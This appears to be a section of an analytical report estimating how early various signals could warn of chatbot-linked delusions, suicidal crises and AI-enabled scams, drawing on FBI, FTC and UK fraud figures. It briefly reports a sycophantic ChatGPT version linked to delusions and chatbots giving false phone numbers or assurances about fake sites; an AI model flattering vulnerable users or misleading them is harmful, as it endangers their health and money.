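Harm here means a first emergency visit or hospital admission in cases of delusion, and an attempt or death in suicidal crises. We assume the first public report follows the harm by 20 to 97 weeks, as it did in the four deaths with known dates. No one has measured this delay for delusions, so it could be quite different. A signal's lead over the first public report is its lead over the harm plus this delay.

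Estimates for slow delusions, in weeks:

| Signal | First trace | Time to process and detect | Lead over harm | Lead over reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's session data and flags | 2 to 13 before harm | 1 to 4 | −2 to 12 | 18 to 109 |
| Relatives' searches | 1 to 8 before | 1 to 4 | −3 to 7 | 17 to 104 |
| Tagged helpline contacts | 0 to 8 before | 2 to 9 | −9 to 6 | 11 to 103 |
| Clinical notes | 0 to 4 before | 4 to 13 | −13 to 0 | 7 to 97 |
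| Support-group reports | 4 to 26 after | 1 to 4 | −30 to −5 | −10 to 92 |

The 13 weeks for company data and the one week for relatives' searches come from the London case. The longest processing time for helplines is the nine weeks that CUSUM took to detect a slow rise in the earlier example. The figure for clinical notes is even higher because there are few cases each month, and support-group reports come late because people often find the group after they recover. The other figures, including the eight weeks for relatives, are guesses.

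Company data are the only signal likely to come before most of the harm. Searches have the next earliest range of timings, but this depends on enough relatives searching to produce a measurable rise, which is doubtful. Helpline contacts could come first if relatives call early and mention the chatbot, and if the helpline checks its notes every week.

Estimates for sudden suicidal crises, in weeks:

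| Signal | First trace | Time to process and detect | Lead over harm | Lead over reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's flags | 0 to 6 before harm | 1 to 4 | −4 to 5 | 16 to 102 |
| The person's searches | 0 to 1 before | 1 to 4 | −4 to 0 | 16 to 97 |
| Tagged helpline contacts | 0 to 1 before | 2 to 9 | −9 to −1 | 11 to 96 |
| Clinical notes | At the time of harm | 4 to 13 | −13 to −4 | 7 to 93 |

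The six-week figure for company flags comes from Raine's case. If someone tells only the chatbot, the last three rows don't apply, except that a survivor's emergency visit would still produce a clinical note. Someone who calls a helpline repeatedly over several months would leave a much earlier trace than the table shows, but that is no longer a sudden crisis.

The signals nearly always appear before the reports, mainly because the reports are so slow. These lead times also depend on the analyst working inside the organisation that holds the data. The Danish preprint appeared 23 weeks after the last notes it used, longer than the shortest reporting delay assumed here.

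Even a late signal could have protected some users in 2025. If hospitals in several countries had searched their notes every week that spring and had seen a clear rise by 12 June, the warning would have come eight weeks before GPT-5 replaced the sycophantic version. Central Denmark alone could hardly have provided that warning, because it had only 38 possible cases in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch.

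## Scams: the order in which signals appear

The timing of a scam is easier to establish than that of a delusion, but how much warning is possible depends mostly on how long the scam lasts. Someone who hears a cloned voice begging for bail money may pay within the hour, while a victim of investment fraud can keep paying for months.

### Two kinds of AI scam

Criminals use chatbots to write messages, build fake profiles and keep up conversations with many people at once. In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Investment scams accounted for $632 million of those losses.

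The other kind of harm starts when someone asks a chatbot an honest question and gets a false answer, such as a fraudster's phone number instead of an airline's, or an assurance that a fake trading site is genuine. A victim who rang the false number might report it as tech or customer support fraud. The FBI received 47,794 such complaints, and 574 of them mentioned AI. But the 574 include both cases where a chatbot gave out a bad number and cases where fraudsters used AI to write their scripts, so the figure can't show how common false answers are.

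The two harms leave traces in different places. When a criminal uses a chatbot for a scam, the evidence is in the criminal's own conversations with it, which may start before any victim gets a message. The AI company can look for such conversations, as OpenAI's investigators did, but it has no record of them if the criminal runs an open model on a private computer.

When a chatbot gives out a false phone number, the victim's conversation contains it. After one confirmed report, the company could search for everyone else who got the same number and warn them. It could also count how often the chatbot gave the number out, which would measure exposure as well as harm.

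### From first contact to a published figure

Bagdoyan (2026), in *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams*, GAO's testimony to Congress, describes a scam as three steps: the scammer makes contact, draws the victim into a story and asks for money. Early warning also depends on what the victim does in between and afterwards. The two kinds of scam might typically go like this:

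| Step | Cloned voice | Investment fraud | Who has a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | A phone call | A text, advert or dating-app message | Phone company or platform |
| Doubt | Perhaps a call to the relative | A search for the company's name | Phone company or search engine |
| Payment | Within hours | Repeated over weeks or months | Bank or cryptocurrency exchange |
| Realisation | When the real relative answers | When a withdrawal fails | Often nobody |
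| Report to the bank | The same day, if at all | After the withdrawal fails | Bank |
| Official complaint | Days later, if at all | Weeks later, if at all | Police or government agency |
| Published statistics | Months later | Months later | Anyone |

According to the FBI, the fake platform in a typical cryptocurrency investment fraud shows invented profits, and the scammers offer loans so that the victim can invest more. When the victim tries to withdraw money, the scammers demand taxes and fees. The victim may therefore be most pleased with the investment shortly before the largest loss. A count of complaints would miss people at this stage, just as it would have missed the delighted ChatGPT users who wrote to OpenAI's leaders.

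Outsiders can sometimes spot a slow scam before the victim does. In 2025 the FBI's Operation Level Up contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% didn't know they were being scammed. One was about to sell her house to invest $500,000. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved victims $226 million, or about $60,000 each, though this presumably depends on guesses about how much more they would have paid.

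A signal that comes after the first payment can still come before most of the loss. Suppose a victim pays $1,000 in week 4, $10,000 in week 8 and $50,000 in week 14, then tries to withdraw the money in week 20. A warning in week 10 would come six weeks after the first payment but could still prevent the $50,000 payment, which is 82% of the total.

With a fast scam, a warning is more likely to protect the next victim than the first. In March 2025 an elderly person in Missouri complained to the FBI about an email that gave false instructions for a payment of more than $1.3 million. The FBI got the receiving bank to freeze the account. The next month a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank alerted the sending bank, which recalled the money. A single account number was enough to stop the second payment,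 without anyone having to detect a rise in complaints or other signals. The FBI doesn't mention AI in this case, but the same approach would work for an AI scam.

Speed matters a great deal in these cases. The FBI tried to stop 3,900 fraudulent transfers in 2025 and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved.

Some scammers deliberately delay the victim's report to the bank by posing as the bank, so the victim has no reason to call it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) notes that some of the costliest impersonation scams start with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name, that persuades people to move their money to "protect" it.

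### Searches made before paying

A search such as "is this company real" can come before any loss, which makes it more promising than most of the signals considered so far. But few people will search for any one fake trading site, so its score in Google Trends will probably be 0. Searches for broader terms such as "investment scam" are common enough to measure, but they also rise after warnings. After the FBI issued an alert about fake investment clubs on 3 July 2025, many of the people who searched for the subject had probably never heard from a scammer.

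Searches can also rise while losses fall, because some people who look up a site learn that it is fake and don't pay. For example, 1,000 people might look up a fake trading site one week, and 400 of them go on to pay. If a warning then appears at the top of the search results, 2,000 people might look up the site the next week and only 100 pay. Searches like these probably track attempted scams more closely than losses, so they could show that a new scam is spreading and still fail a Granger test against losses.

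People who ask a chatbot instead don't show up in search data, and a false assurance from the chatbot could lead them to pay.

Fraud complaints would make a much better outcome series than anything available for mental-health crises. The FBI receives almost 3,000 complaints a day and asks victims for full details of their transactions, so it could presumably date each loss by when the victim paid. The payment date matters because people also look up a company after losing money to it, and some complain a few days later. If an analyst used complaint dates, those searches would seem to give early warning even though the victims had already paid.

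Complaints that mention AI averaged about 430 a week in 2025, which is also enough to show a fairly small rise. If they vary three times as much as independent events would, as in the helpline example, an alarm would go off at about 617 a week, or 1.4 times the average. But such a rise might come from people mentioning AI more often.

### Who complains, and when the public finds out

The FBI publishes its figures once a year. Its report for 2025, released on 6 April 2026, covered 1,008,597 complaints and $20.9 billion in losses, according to Crowdfund Insider's *FBI Warns of Surging Cryptocurrency and AI-Driven Fraud Costing US Consumers Billions* (2026). A complaint made on 1 January 2025 therefore took 460 days to appear in the published total, and one made on 31 December took 96.

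The FTC runs a larger database, which received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion. The agency's summary of fraud trends for Congress, in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), gives figures by type of scam, payment method and first contact, but none for AI. The public gets updates every quarter, according to an FTC notice carried by the Fernandina Observer, so a report from the first day of a quarter is at least three months old when it appears.

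Adding the FTC and FBI totals together would count some complaints twice, because the FTC's database includes complaints from the FBI. Bagdoyan found that the US government has no single estimate of the number of scams and no common definition of a scam.

The totals can also change for reasons unrelated to fraud. Nearly 180 sources feed the FTC's database, and Apple, LinkedIn and Zelle (a payment service) host links to the FTC's reporting site. A new link in a popular app could raise the count even if the amount of fraud stayed the same.

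Report Fraud replaced Action Fraud as the national fraud reporting service for England and Wales on 4 December 2025, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *Report Fraud* (2025). The full public launch followed on 20 January 2026, according to City of London Police's *Report Fraud launches* (2026). If the new service is easier to use, reports may rise in 2026 even if fraud doesn't.

Only 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau (a private organisation that handles consumer complaints), according to research cited by the FTC. Allowing for under-reporting, the FTC estimates that fraud could have cost Americans as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, about 16 times the losses people reported.

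British figures show a similar gap. The consumer organisation Which? compares an official estimate of 4.1 million frauds in England and Wales in the year to June 2025 with 302,280 reports to Action Fraud, about 7% as many. When it surveyed 1,012 fraud victims in 2024, 19% had told Action Fraud and 63% had told their bank. Banks probably also hear sooner, because victims want their money back.

Complaints can show the trend in fraud despite under-reporting if the share of victims who complain stays the same. When that share is low, a change of a few percentage points can look like a large change in fraud. Investment-fraud complaints to the FBI rose by 52% in 2025. Complaints would have risen by that much with no increase in victims if the share who complained had gone from 4.8% in 2024 to 7.3% in 2025.

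Bagdoyan says that older adults are less likely to report scams and tend to lose more money, although a Justice Department study found that they experience fraud at the same rate as younger people. A scam in which a cloned voice imitates a grandchild could therefore spread for some time without much effect on the complaint figures.

### Why victims often can't tell that AI was involved

The FBI marks a complaint as "AI related" if the information in it refers to AI. The label therefore depends on what victims know and choose to mention. Few of them mention AI, even for scams that chatbots make easier:

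| Type of fraud | Complaints in 2025 | Mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Romance and other abuse of trust | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
| Tech or customer support | 47,794 | 574 | 1.2% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |

These shares may be somewhat too low, because the FBI's breakdown by type of crime covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints that mention AI.

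In business email compromise, a criminal poses by email as an executive or supplier and asks for a payment. The FBI points out that a chatbot can quickly write convincing versions of these emails. But an accountant who reads a well-written request can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, even after learning that the request was fake.

A cloned voice is easier to recognise afterwards than text from a chatbot, because once the victim reaches the real relative, they know that someone imitated the voice, even if they aren't sure how. The label therefore probably captures fake audio and video better than it captures chatbot text.

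Some complaints may carry the label even though the scammer used no AI. An investment scheme might advertise an AI trading program that doesn't exist, and the victim would naturally mention it. The FTC has taken action against companies that exaggerated how much money their AI products could make for customers. Such complaints could explain part of the relatively high share for investment fraud.

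The FBI has published this count for only one year, so it doesn't yet show a trend. An increase in the 2026 figure could mean that criminals are using AI more, that victims are better at recognising it or that more people have heard of it. Mind's safeguarding figures suggest that recognition alone can change a count a great deal.

### The trend in deepfake scams

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* tries to measure whether investment scams that use deepfakes (fake video, images or voices made with AI) are becoming more harmful. Mengesha and colleagues asked how many Americans exposed to such scams lost money in 2024 and in 2025. The AI Incident Database had 13 matching entries for 2024 and 21 for 2025, but a software estimate of victims in 2025 ranged from 23 to 970,166.

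They therefore used complaints to the FBI. About 42,000 complaints in 2024 and 62,000 in 2025 concerned cryptocurrency investment fraud, which the FBI associates with AI-generated media. If only about one victim in 20 complains, there would have been roughly 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025.

Both figures are very rough. Nobody knows how many of these scams used deepfakes. The complaint rate comes from surveys from 2005 to 2017. It covers complaints to any government body, not only the FBI, so the true number of victims could be higher. The number could be lower if people who lose their savings are more likely to complain than people who lose $50. Multiplying both years' figures by the same number doesn't change the trend, so the estimate of a 1.5-fold rise still depends on the share of victims who complain staying constant.

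Exposure was even harder to estimate, because it should include every attempt, and most attempts fail. Scammers don't publish how many people they contact, and people who delete a suspicious message rarely report it. The paper cites security-industry figures such as a fourfold rise in deepfakes detected worldwide from 2023 to 2024, and a 1,300% rise in deepfake fraud attempts at contact centres from 2024 to 2025. These figures cover different kinds of attack in different years, so they suggest exposure rose but don't show by how much.

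The answer depends on the size of that rise. If the number of victims rose 1.5-fold and attempts rose only 1.2-fold, each attempt became 25% more harmful on average. If attempts instead tripled, each became half as harmful on average. Mengesha and colleagues thought it more likely than not that exposure had grown faster than harm, but they called the trend unclassifiable because the evidence was too weak to decide.

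Measuring exposure by the number of people who could be targeted wouldn't help much. About 96% of American adults use the internet, and that share has barely changed since 2023, so dividing by it leaves the rise in victims almost unchanged. Mengesha and colleagues say that fraud using cloned voices can be classified only with this kind of denominator, which they consider weak.

Searches to check whether a site is a scam might provide a better early signal. A search company could take a list of confirmed scam sites and count how many people looked up each name in the weeks before anyone exposed it. The count would miss people who never check, but it would include many who checked and then didn't pay, who are almost entirely absent from complaint data.

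### Estimated lead times

All the figures below are estimates, and most are guesses. The calculation is the same as for mental-health crises, except that the formal report is the victim's official complaint.

For fast scams, harm means the payment, which the estimates place on the same day as the first call. They assume that the complaint follows 1 to 30 days later. All figures are in days:

| Signal | First trace | Time to process and detect | Lead over harm | Lead over reporting |
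|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company's records of the scammer | 1 to 30 before payment | 7 to 28 | −27 to 23 | −26 to 53 |
| Scam-checking searches | The same day | 7 to 28 | −28 to −7 | −27 to 23 |
| Victims' reports to banks | 0 to 2 after | 1 to 7 | −9 to −1 | −8 to 29 |

For slow scams, harm means the largest payment, and the estimates assume that the complaint follows 1 to 26 weeks later. All figures are in weeks:

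| Signal | First trace | Time to process and detect | Lead over harm | Lead over reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company's records of the scammer | 4 to 26 before largest payment | 1 to 4 | 0 to 25 | 1 to 51 |
| Scam-checking searches | 0 to 12 before | 1 to 4 | −4 to 11 | −3 to 37 |
| Unusual transfers seen by banks | 1 to 12 before | 1 to 4 | −3 to 11 | −2 to 37 |

The AI company's records come first in both tables, but only if the criminals use that company's product and the company recognises what they are doing. Searches could warn of many slow scams before the victim makes the largest payment. In fast scams, searches come too late to help the people who make them, and even a bank's daily count of reports would mostly help later victims. To protect the first victim, the bank would have to question the transfer before sending it.

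Early signals of scams generally precede reports by much less time than those of mental-health crises, because a fraud victim can complain the next day, while the link to a chatbot took months to become public in the four deaths with known dates. This comparison applies only to people who can see complaints as they arrive. Anyone relying on the FBI's annual report has to wait another 14 to 66 weeks.
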